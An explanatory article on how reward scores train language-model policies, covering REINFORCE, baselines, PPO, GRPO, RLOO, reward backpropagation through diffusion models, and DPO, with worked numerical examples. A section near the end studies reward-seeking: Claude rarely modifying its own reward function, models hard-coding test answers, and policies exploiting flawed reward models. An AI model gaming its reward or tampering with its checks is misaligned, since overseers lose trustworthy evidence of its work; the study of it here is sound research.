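Several large developers now use generative reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer uses conventional scalar reward models for its V4 series. Instead, the policy judges responses against written criteria (rubrics), and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its other abilities. Judging and writing share parameters, so an update for judging also changes how the model writes. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA uses a separate judge, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. The judge reasons about two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

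*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as well, but adds that developers often document these practices only partially.

Written judgements take far more computation than scalar scores. NVIDIA's method compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so 16 responses would need 120 written judgements, while a scalar model would need 16 forward passes and no generated text. To reduce this computation, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses a single model that can switch between a quick scalar score and a written analysis.

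Scalar scoring remains in use. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. The rules are precise but cover only what engineers can express as rules. The outcome models are efficient and give consistent scores, but a policy can exploit their flaws more easily than those of the generative models, whose scores vary more.

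## How reward scores change the policy without a gradient through the reward model

In the last stage of RLHF, the algorithm trains the policy using a formula for the gradient that needs only the score from the reward model. Backpropagation can't run from the score through the reward model and into the policy, because the policy chooses its tokens at random.

### Where the chain rule breaks

Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.2. To choose, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and picks A if u is below 0.8. If u is 0.5, it picks A, and it would still pick A if a parameter change moved the probability to 0.801 or 0.799. The derivative of the chosen token with respect to the probability is therefore zero. The choice changes only when the probability crosses u, and at that point the derivative does not exist. A backward pass through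 this step would give every policy parameter a gradient of zero.

Backpropagation can pass through a random draw if the result varies smoothly with the distribution's parameters. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The draw equals μ + σz, where the distribution of z does not depend on the parameters. Its derivative is 1 with respect to μ and z with respect to σ. A sampled token has no such differentiable formula because tokens are discrete, although some methods replace the draw with a smooth approximation.

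Using the slope of the score in place of the true derivative gives wrong answers. Suppose a unit outputs y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 otherwise, and the score is y². The average score is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1. But the slope of y² is 2y, which averages 2p. If the score is y³ instead, the unit gets the same scores, so the derivative is still 1, but the average slope is 3p. The true derivative depends only on the scores at 0 and 1, while the slopes also depend on the score function's values near those points, at outputs the unit never produces.

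### The score-function identity

Although a sampled response changes in jumps, the average reward over all possible responses changes smoothly. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and r(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

where Σ means the sum over all possible responses. The policy's parameters θ affect the probabilities, but they do not affect the reward for a given text. The gradient is therefore

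∇J(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

No computer could add up this sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so one can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇log π(y):

∇J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

E is the average over responses drawn from the policy. This equation is called the score-function identity because statisticians call ∇log π(y) the score, which is unrelated to the reward model's score. An algorithm can use the identity to estimate the gradient by sampling responses, multiplying each one's ∇log π(y) by its reward, and averaging the results.

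The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so backpropagation computes ∇log π(y) just as it does in pretraining. In Lambert's code, the loss for a response is its negative log-probability multiplied by a number that acts as a constant. If that number is a reward of 1, the response has the same gradient it would have as pretraining text. A reward of 2 doubles that gradient, and a reward of −1 reverses it.

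Williams named this family of algorithms REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability. He proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers the expected reward, and that with a single learning rate it equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward. The paper also covers networks in which only the output is random, as in language models. REINFORCE supplies the error signal at the output, and backpropagation carries it through the layers below.

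### Three responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0

Suppose the policy can give only three responses, A, B and C, with one logit each. All three logits are 0, so each response has a probability of 1/3. The reward model scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, so the expected reward is 0.5.

For a softmax, the derivative of log π(y) is 1 minus the probability for the sampled response's own logit, and minus the probability for every other logit. Sampling A therefore gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The table multiplies each of these lists by the reward:

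| Sampled response | Reward | Estimate for logit A | Logit B | Logit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.167 | +0.333 | −0.167 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | +0.167 | 0 | −0.167 |

The last row is the exact gradient. Each entry equals the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward, so B's entry is zero because its reward equals the expected reward. The algorithm adds the gradient because the aim is to raise the reward. A step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28, and the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.555.

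### Two reward models with the same scores

A good way to test whether a reward model's internal workings matter is to replace it with a different one. Suppose we represent each response by a number x, with x = 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The first reward model returns x. The second returns x + 8x(x − 0.5)(x − 1), whose extra term is zero for all three responses.

| Response | Score from both models | Slope of the first model | Slope of the second model |
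|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A gradient through the reward model would depend on these slopes, and at B the two models' gradients would point in opposite directions. The policy gradient is (+0.167, 0, −0.167) with either model, because the calculation uses only the scores. If the two models give the same score to every possible response, training runs with the same random draws are identical.

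The score can therefore come from anything that returns a number, including a person or a program that checks a math answer. This is why the same algorithms also work for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The disadvantage is that the policy gets very little information from each response. A reward model's derivatives could show which part of a response lowered its score, but the policy gradient applies the same multiplier to every token. Williams contrasts backpropagation, which uses knowledge of how each unit affects the next, with REINFORCE, which relies on the correlation between random variations in output and the reward. He reports that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it worked, and slowest when a single reward arrived at the end of many steps, as it does for a language model.

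### Variance and baselines

REINFORCE is slow mainly because its individual gradient estimates are noisy. In the example, sampling B gives a gradient that lowers the logit of A, even though A is the best response. The estimates are accurate only when averaged over many samples.

The noise gets much worse if all the rewards are large. Suppose the reward model adds 10 to every score, making the rewards 11, 10.5 and 10. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it depends only on differences between scores. The exact gradient doesn't change, but each single-sample update now strongly raises the probability of the sampled response, even if it is C. The average squared error of a single-sample estimate rises from 0.22 to 73.6. Averaging about 1,300 samples would bring the typical error down to the length of the gradient.

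The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This does not change the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇1 = 0

The baseline can depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response is than the policy's average. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5, the advantages are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Sampling A now raises its logit by 0.333 and lowers the others by 0.167, sampling B changes nothing, and sampling C lowers C's logit. The average update is still (+0.167, 0, −0.167), but the squared error falls from 0.22 to 0.056, and adding 10 to every reward no longer has an effect.

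A baseline can also affect the final policy. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each update makes the sampled response more likely, so a run of unlucky draws can make the policy settle on an inferior response. Williams describes this as a biased random walk. With two possible outputs and a baseline between their rewards, every update favours the better output.

Sometimes a baseline other than the average reward gives the gradient estimate less variance. Williams cites simulations by Peter Dayan in which learning was slightly faster with the optimal baseline, but that baseline is harder to estimate. Another option is to train a network to predict the reward and use its prediction as the baseline. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton et al., 1999) showed how to use a learned estimate of the advantage in the gradient, and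 proved that a version of this approach converges to a locally optimal policy.

### What RLOO, GRPO and PPO add

The main algorithms in RLHF all multiply ∇log π by an advantage. They differ in how they estimate the advantage and in whether they limit the size of each update:

| Algorithm | Baseline | Advantages for rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 | Limit on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Average reward of the other responses | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | None |
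| GRPO | Average reward of the group | 1.22, 0, −1.22, after division by the standard deviation | Clipping |
| PPO | Prediction of a value network at each token | Vary from token to token | Clipping |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples several responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, so it does not depend on that response and the gradient estimate stays unbiased. In the example, A's baseline is 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0, which gives an advantage of 0.75.

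GRPO includes the response's own reward in the average, which alone would only shrink RLOO's advantages by a constant factor, here to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which matters more because it changes the relative weight of different prompts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with eight answers per prompt. The division doubles the advantages if four answers are correct and triples them if only one is. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division to avoid this bias. But this gives less weight to hard prompts with a single correct answer, which may be the most useful ones.

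How an algorithm averages over tokens also affects the gradient. Standard GRPO averages within each response first, so each token in a 100-token response gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a fixed length for all responses.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm associated with early RLHF and ChatGPT, uses a value network to estimate a separate advantage for each token. The value network predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose a response has three tokens and a final reward of 1, and the predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9:

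| Token | Predicted reward before it | Change in prediction | Final reward minus prediction | Blend with λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.465 |
| Second | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.6 | 0.595 |
| Third | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The change in prediction suggests that the second token accounted for most of the improvement, but this estimate is only as reliable as the value network. The final reward minus the prediction relies less on the network but is noisier, because it also depends on how all later tokens happen to be sampled. Generalized Advantage Estimation combines the two. It adds the current change to the later ones, multiplying each later change by λ once for every token it is ahead. According to Lambert, λ = 0.95 is a common choice for language models.

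PPO also lets the algorithm take several gradient steps on the same responses. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them, so PPO uses the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the response was sampled. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. At the first step ρ is 1 and its gradient is ∇log π, so the update is an ordinary policy gradient. With ε = 0.2, a token sampled at probability 0.5 has zero gradient once its probability rises above 0.6 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.4 if its advantage is negative. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way for its advantage keeps its gradient.

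With only one step per batch, clipping never takes effect. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used four PPO steps per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. Clipping can remove the gradient from rare but important tokens. A newer method, CISPO, caps the ratio and applies a stop-gradient to it, so every token still contributes to the gradient.

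### When another copy writes the responses

The score-function identity assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained. Large systems usually generate text on separate processors, using a copy of the policy that may be slightly out of date or use different arithmetic. Even small differences can bias the gradient, because the proof that baselines add no bias no longer holds.

For example, suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the copy samples the first 60% of the time. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the first logit is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 instead of zero. If both tokens have an advantage of 1, the update raises the first logit even though neither token is better.

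One common correction multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2. Lambert also describes score centering, a 2026 method that subtracts the average derivative under the copy's probabilities, which is 0.1 in this example. Storing the copy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token would take too much memory, so the method stores only the largest ones and approximates the rest.

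### The KL penalty

Without any restraint, these updates would keep moving probability towards the response with the highest score. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. The usual form subtracts the charge from the reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made a response four times as likely as it is under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14. The penalty is negative for a response that has become less likely, but the average penalty, β times the KL divergence, is never negative.

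In the three-response example, if the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3 and β is 0.5, the best trade-off gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With no penalty, the best policy would always choose A.

The KL penalty depends on the policy's parameters, but the algorithm can still treat R(y) as a constant. Differentiating the penalty directly would add −β E[∇log π(y)] to the gradient, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline has no effect on average. PPO applies the penalty to each token's reward, while RLOO sums it over the response. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term, so the backward pass differentiates it. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty.

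### Which networks receive gradients

In standard RLHF with PPO, only two of the four networks receive gradients at this stage:

| Network | Receives a gradient? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | The policy-gradient loss, plus the KL term if it is part of the loss |
| Value network | Yes | The squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed |
| Reward model | No | It only runs forward, to score responses |
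| Reference model | No | It only runs forward, to give the probabilities for the KL penalty |

RLOO and GRPO have no value network, so only the policy receives a gradient.

PPO applies a stop-gradient to the advantages, so the policy's loss does not affect the value network. Without the stop-gradient, training would push the value network to underestimate rewards, because lower predictions would reduce the policy's loss.

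### Does the policy learn to pursue reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO do not, in general, produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He was disputing the idea that a trained agent has reward as its goal, which can be suggested by the common description of reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximise reward.

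Turner's argument starts from the role of reward in training, which is to determine how an update changes the network. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The computations that led to the reward were probably about trash, so the updates strengthen them. If the robot later discovers what the button does, nothing in its training has made it value the button. A robot that cares about clearing trash would have a reason to avoid pressing the button, since the resulting updates could make it care about the button instead.

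Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such.

The policy-gradient formula supports the first part of this argument, because the update uses the reward and the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities without requiring the policy to represent reward. However, the update follows the gradient of expected reward on average, so it tends to reinforce any internal reasoning that leads to higher rewards, including reasoning about how to get reward.

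This matters most when the reward and the task differ. Because a reward model makes mistakes, a policy that predicts its judgements can score higher than one that just does the task well. *Physics of RL* argues that patterns of thought that correlate with high reward become more common during training, and that reward-seeking always correlates with high reward. Turner's reply about selection is weaker here, because doing the task no longer earns as much reward as pursuing reward directly. But training can strengthen reward-seeking only after it appears in some of the sampled responses.

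Language models are more likely to think about reward in the first place, because they have already read about it during pretraining. In a later essay, Turner withdrew his earlier argument that agents would not think about reward early in training, and said he considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce direct reward optimization spontaneously. He also distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.

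As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that such tampering was rare, but a model can also seek reward without tampering, by giving whatever answers it expects to score well. Turner acknowledges that such motives are hard to test. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

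More recent work tests this broader kind of reward-seeking, which OpenAI defines as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether as an end in itself or to protect some other goal. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to distinguish reward-seeking from pursuing the intended task. The researchers train a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes to match. They found that sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences can increase during reinforcement learning. In a version of gpt-oss-120b deliberately trained to exploit its rewards, the average shift towards those preferences was 86%, compared with 33% for the original model.

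These results are strong evidence against assuming that policies stay indifferent to reward, but they do not refute Turner's narrower prediction about models trying to influence the reward signal itself after standard training.

Training could also favour goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might seek deployment or strong reinforcement of each action. High reward does not guarantee reinforcement, because in GRPO the advantages are all zero when every response in a group gets the same reward.

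## Methods that give the policy an unbroken gradient

The policy gradient uses one number per response, although a reward model could also supply derivatives that show how to change the response. Random token choices stop those derivatives from reaching the policy. One solution is to make the whole path from the policy to the reward differentiable, which can be done exactly for some image models and approximately for text. The other is to train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

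### Backpropagating a reward through an image model

A diffusion model makes an image out of random noise. Its network estimates the noise in the current image, the program removes part of it, and the process repeats, often for 50 steps. In a common version called DDIM, only the starting noise is random. Once the program has drawn that noise, the final image x₀ is a smooth function of the network's weights. The chain rule can then run from the reward r back through the reward model and through every denoising step:

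∂r/∂xₜ = ∂r/∂xₜ₋₁ × ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

Each step uses the same weights, so their gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the steps, as in a recurrent network.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) named this method DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images that score highly on a network that rates beauty from 1 to 10, and their methods raised the score more than 200 times as fast as reinforcement learning. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. With a reward model trained on about 800,000 human choices between images, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while reinforcement learning took about 23 hours on the same four processors. People also preferred the quality of AlignProp's images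 in 82% of comparisons with the reinforcement learning model, and judged them more consistent with the prompt in 64%.

The main obstacle is memory, because the backward pass needs the activations from every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the requirement at about 20 gigabytes for one step on one image, or about a terabyte for 50 steps. They froze the model's 800 million parameters and trained small added weight matrices (LoRA) with 800,000 parameters, which halved the memory to 512 gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing then cut it to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per training step.

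Clark and colleagues saw the gradient explode as they backpropagated through more of the 50 steps, and clipping only partly helped. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through all 50, the model produced the same image regardless of the prompt within two passes through the data. Both groups therefore used a stop-gradient so that only the last K steps contribute to the gradient.

The two groups disagree about the best K. Clark and colleagues got the most reward for their computation with K = 1. Even this changed the early steps of generation, because all the steps share the same weights. Prabhudesai and colleagues got an average reward of 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10, and 3.30 when they drew K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The two groups used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different training schedules, so comparing their results doesn't establish which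 choice of K is best.

Models trained with a shorter backward pass still exploited the reward. Clark and colleagues' models improved at first but eventually produced very similar high-scoring images. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for generating images of bears, dogs and mice that an image classifier would label "cat". The trained model kept the animals' shapes but gave them catlike textures, because the classifier responds strongly to texture. To limit such effects, the researchers scaled down the LoRA weights after training, which worked better than a KL penalty or stopping early. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) still lists over-optimisation of the reward among the field's open problems.

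### Soft tokens and straight-through estimates

Text has no counterpart to a slightly different pixel, but a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. A program can therefore feed the reward model a soft token, which is an average of all the embeddings weighted by the policy's probabilities:

e_soft = q₁E₁ + q₂E₂ + … + q_KE_K

Here qₖ is the probability of token k and Eₖ is its embedding. This average varies smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass through it. But the reward model was trained on real tokens. If the policy gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, the reward model receives a point halfway between their embeddings, and nothing in its training determined the score it gives there.

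The straight-through estimator avoids the unfamiliar input. In the forward pass, the reward model reads the sampled token. In the backward pass, the program pretends that it read the soft one:

e = e_soft + stop(e_hard − e_soft)

The two soft terms cancel, so e equals e_hard, but the gradient passes only through the first term. The reward model now scores real text, but the gradient is biased because it uses the reward's slope at one token to estimate the score of every other token.

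In the earlier example of three equally likely responses, with x = 1, 0.5 and 0, both methods can go badly wrong if the reward model is the second one, x + 8x(x − 0.5)(x − 1). Both methods multiply a slope of the reward by (0.167, 0, −0.167), which is how the average x depends on the three logits:

| Method | Slope used | Gradient for logits A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy gradient | None | +0.167, 0, −0.167 |
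| Soft input, x = 0.5 | −1 | −0.167, 0, +0.167 |
| Straight-through, averaged over samples | (5 − 1 + 5)/3 = 3 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 |

The soft input makes the worst response more likely. The straight-through estimate has the right direction but is three times too large. If the extra term had a minus sign, the scores would be the same, but the soft input would give the right direction and the straight-through estimate the wrong one. If the reward were just x, all three gradients would agree. Both methods therefore depend on the reward being close to linear between tokens.

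The Gumbel-softmax relaxation adds the randomness of sampling to a soft token. For each token, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = −log(−log u), and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. The token with the largest sum is an exact random sample from the policy. Picking the largest sum is not differentiable, so the program instead divides the sums by a temperature τ and applies a softmax.

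Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the uniform draws used to generate their Gumbel noise are 0.5 and 0.6. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives 0.14 and −0.94. With τ = 1, the result is a mixture of 75% of the first token and 25% of the second. With τ = 0.1, it is 99.998% of the first token, which is almost a real token, but the derivative of that share with respect to the first token's logit falls from 0.19 to 0.0002. If the two sums had been equal, the derivative at τ = 0.1 would have been 2.5. A low temperature makes the gradients nearly always tiny and occasionally very large, which is why *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the temperature as a trade between bias and variance.

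Engineers often combine the two ideas by using the hard token in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax mixture in the backward pass. *UniRL* (2025) does this in a model that both generates and interprets images, so that errors in interpretation can also train the generator.

Another estimator, ReinMax, reduces the bias by averaging the slopes at both tokens when it estimates the difference between their scores. In the earlier example of a unit with a score of y², it gives the correct derivative of 1 instead of 2p. The lower bias comes with higher variance. In a small image model with discrete internal codes, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

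### Reward guidance for diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masks and fill in several tokens at each step, in no fixed order. At every step they produce probabilities for all the masked positions at once, so a program can use the reward model's gradient to find how to improve the whole draft before filling in more tokens.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, do this with a mixture of soft and hard tokens. Their method, EntRGi, gives the reward model the input

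e = (1 − w)e_soft + w e_hard

where w is the entropy of the policy's prediction at that position divided by the largest possible entropy. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread. If the model is almost sure of a token, the soft token is already close to a real embedding, so EntRGi uses it and gets a more accurate gradient. If many tokens are plausible, the soft token would be far from any real one, so EntRGi relies mostly on the sampled token. The gradient passes through the soft token in either case. The program takes three gradient steps on the logits, fills in some tokens, and moves on.

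The researchers compared EntRGi with soft tokens alone, with an earlier straight-through method called APS, and with best-of-N, which generates four responses without guidance and keeps the best. The table shows the reward of the best of four responses from Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model, on three sets of prompts. The last column shows the average rating from an independent 72-billion-parameter judge across the three sets.

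| Method | Reward-Bench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 2.99 | 1.65 | 5.11 | 4.03 |
| Soft tokens | 3.95 | 2.30 | 5.45 | 4.07 |
| APS (straight-through) | 3.62 | 1.87 | 5.11 | 4.05 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 2.44 | 5.70 | 4.09 |

EntRGi did best on two of the three sets, and its difference from soft tokens on Reward-Bench-2 is well within the reported uncertainty of about 0.3. The independent judge's ratings improved much less than the reward model's scores. When the researchers took more than four gradient steps, the judge's ratings collapsed, a sign that the method had begun to exploit the reward model.

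These results concern generation with fixed weights. To train the model, Tejaswi and colleagues generate guided responses and then raise their log-probability, as in ordinary training on good examples. The reward gradient shapes the responses but does not pass into the weights. After the same number of training steps, the average reward was up to 70% higher than with diffu-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for these models. However, backpropagating through the reward model takes time, and the new method was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

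It also helps if the policy and the reward model divide text into tokens the same way. For LLaDA, another diffusion language model, only 45% or 55% of the vocabulary matched that of the reward models, and tokens without a match received no gradient. Guided training still beat diffu-GRPO, but by at most 0.52 points of reward, compared with 0.90 for Dream.

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* applies a related method to models that design DNA and proteins. It uses Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate the reward gradient through entire generation runs to the model's weights.

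### Attempts on ordinary language models

Most language models write one token at a time. In a policy-gradient update, the finished tokens are fixed inputs, so the backward pass is only as deep as the network. With soft or straight-through tokens, the gradient also passes from each token into the calculation that produced it, and from there to earlier tokens. A 500-token response from a 32-layer model can then form a chain of 16,000 layers, which has the memory and gradient problems of a very deep network.

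*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied the straight-through Gumbel-softmax to an ordinary language model. The method reached a test reward of 0.763, compared with 0.510 for PPO, and its gradient had less than a fourteenth of the variance of REINFORCE's. This shows that reward gradients can be backpropagated to such a policy, with less noise than REINFORCE. The higher reward is weaker evidence of better text, because the same gradient also leads towards inputs that the reward model overrates.

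Other researchers have kept the soft tokens but gone back to the policy gradient. In "soft thinking", a model reasons in soft tokens and writes only its answer in real ones. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) notes that backpropagating through the whole soft chain of thought takes a lot of computation, and instead adds random noise to the soft tokens. The noise makes each chain a random sample with a known probability density, which is all that the score-function identity requires. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gumbel noise on the token probabilities for the same purpose. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method raised average accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose by 2.19 points.

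### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sampling step by training the policy on the same pairs of responses that would otherwise train a reward model. Because these responses are already in the dataset, backpropagation can run from the loss to the policy's parameters without passing through a random step.

Lambert gives the derivation in full. It starts from the goal of RLHF with a KL penalty, which for one prompt is to maximise

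J(π) = Σ π(y)[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

The constant Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Putting this expression for r(y) into the goal leaves

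J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The best possible policy is therefore π*.

In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the log-ratios β log(π*/π_ref) are 0.345, −0.155 and −0.655. Each is the original reward minus β log Z, which is 0.655.

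Nobody could calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z cancels. DPO therefore treats the log-ratio of the policy in training as the score and minimises −log sigmoid(d), where

d = β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))

and y₁ is the preferred response. The gradient is

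∇L = −(1 − sigmoid(d)) × β[∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)]

Each part has a counterpart in the training of a reward model:

| Part of the gradient | Bradley-Terry reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a response | r(y), from the linear head | β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) |
| Error | 1 − sigmoid(d) | 1 − sigmoid(d) |
| Derivative of the preferred score | ∇r(y₁) | β∇log π(y₁) |
| Derivative of the rejected score | ∇r(y₂) | β∇log π(y₂) |
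| Parameters that change | The reward model's | The policy's |

The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they affect the error but add no derivatives. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a gap of 0 and an error of 0.5.

β determines how far the policy has to move. To match a 90% preference, the gap has to reach 2.2. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two log-ratios must be 22, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have to grow about 3.6-billion-fold. For two responses of 200 tokens each, an average change of 0.055 in each token's log-probability is enough.

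*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of PPO-based RLHF with almost no tuning. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or its variants. The original paper left open whether a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar prompts as well as one trained with an explicit reward model. The derivation doesn't resolve this because it describes the best policy over all responses, while the training data covers only a few of them.

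### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap alone, so it can fall while the policy becomes less likely to write the response that people preferred. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.1 each, and β is 0.1:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 |
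| Policy 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.608 |
| Policy 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.608 |

In both policies, the preferred response is six times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But Policy 2 has moved probability to responses that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't measure whether they are good.

The gradient shows when this can happen. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of log π for the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g₁ − g₂. Up to a common positive factor, the changes are

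log π(y₁): ‖g₁‖² − g₁·g₂

log π(y₂): g₁·g₂ − ‖g₂‖²

gap: ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

The change in the gap is never negative, but the preferred response loses probability whenever g₁·g₂ is greater than ‖g₁‖². For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (2, 1), the first log-probability changes by −1 and the second by −3, so the gap grows by 2. Such a drop requires gradients that point in similar directions, which may happen when two responses share much of their wording. If every response had its own logit, a small step would always raise the preferred response's probability.

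Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, looked for the effect in six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After individual gradient steps, the score of the preferred response sometimes fell and the score of the rejected one sometimes rose. The base models behaved as expected more often than the instruction-trained ones, though not consistently. The researchers also proved that, for a broad class of methods that includes DPO, adding one more comparison with a very small weight cannot narrow that pair's gap if training has reached a strict local minimum of the loss. No such guarantee holds in general for the probability of either response.

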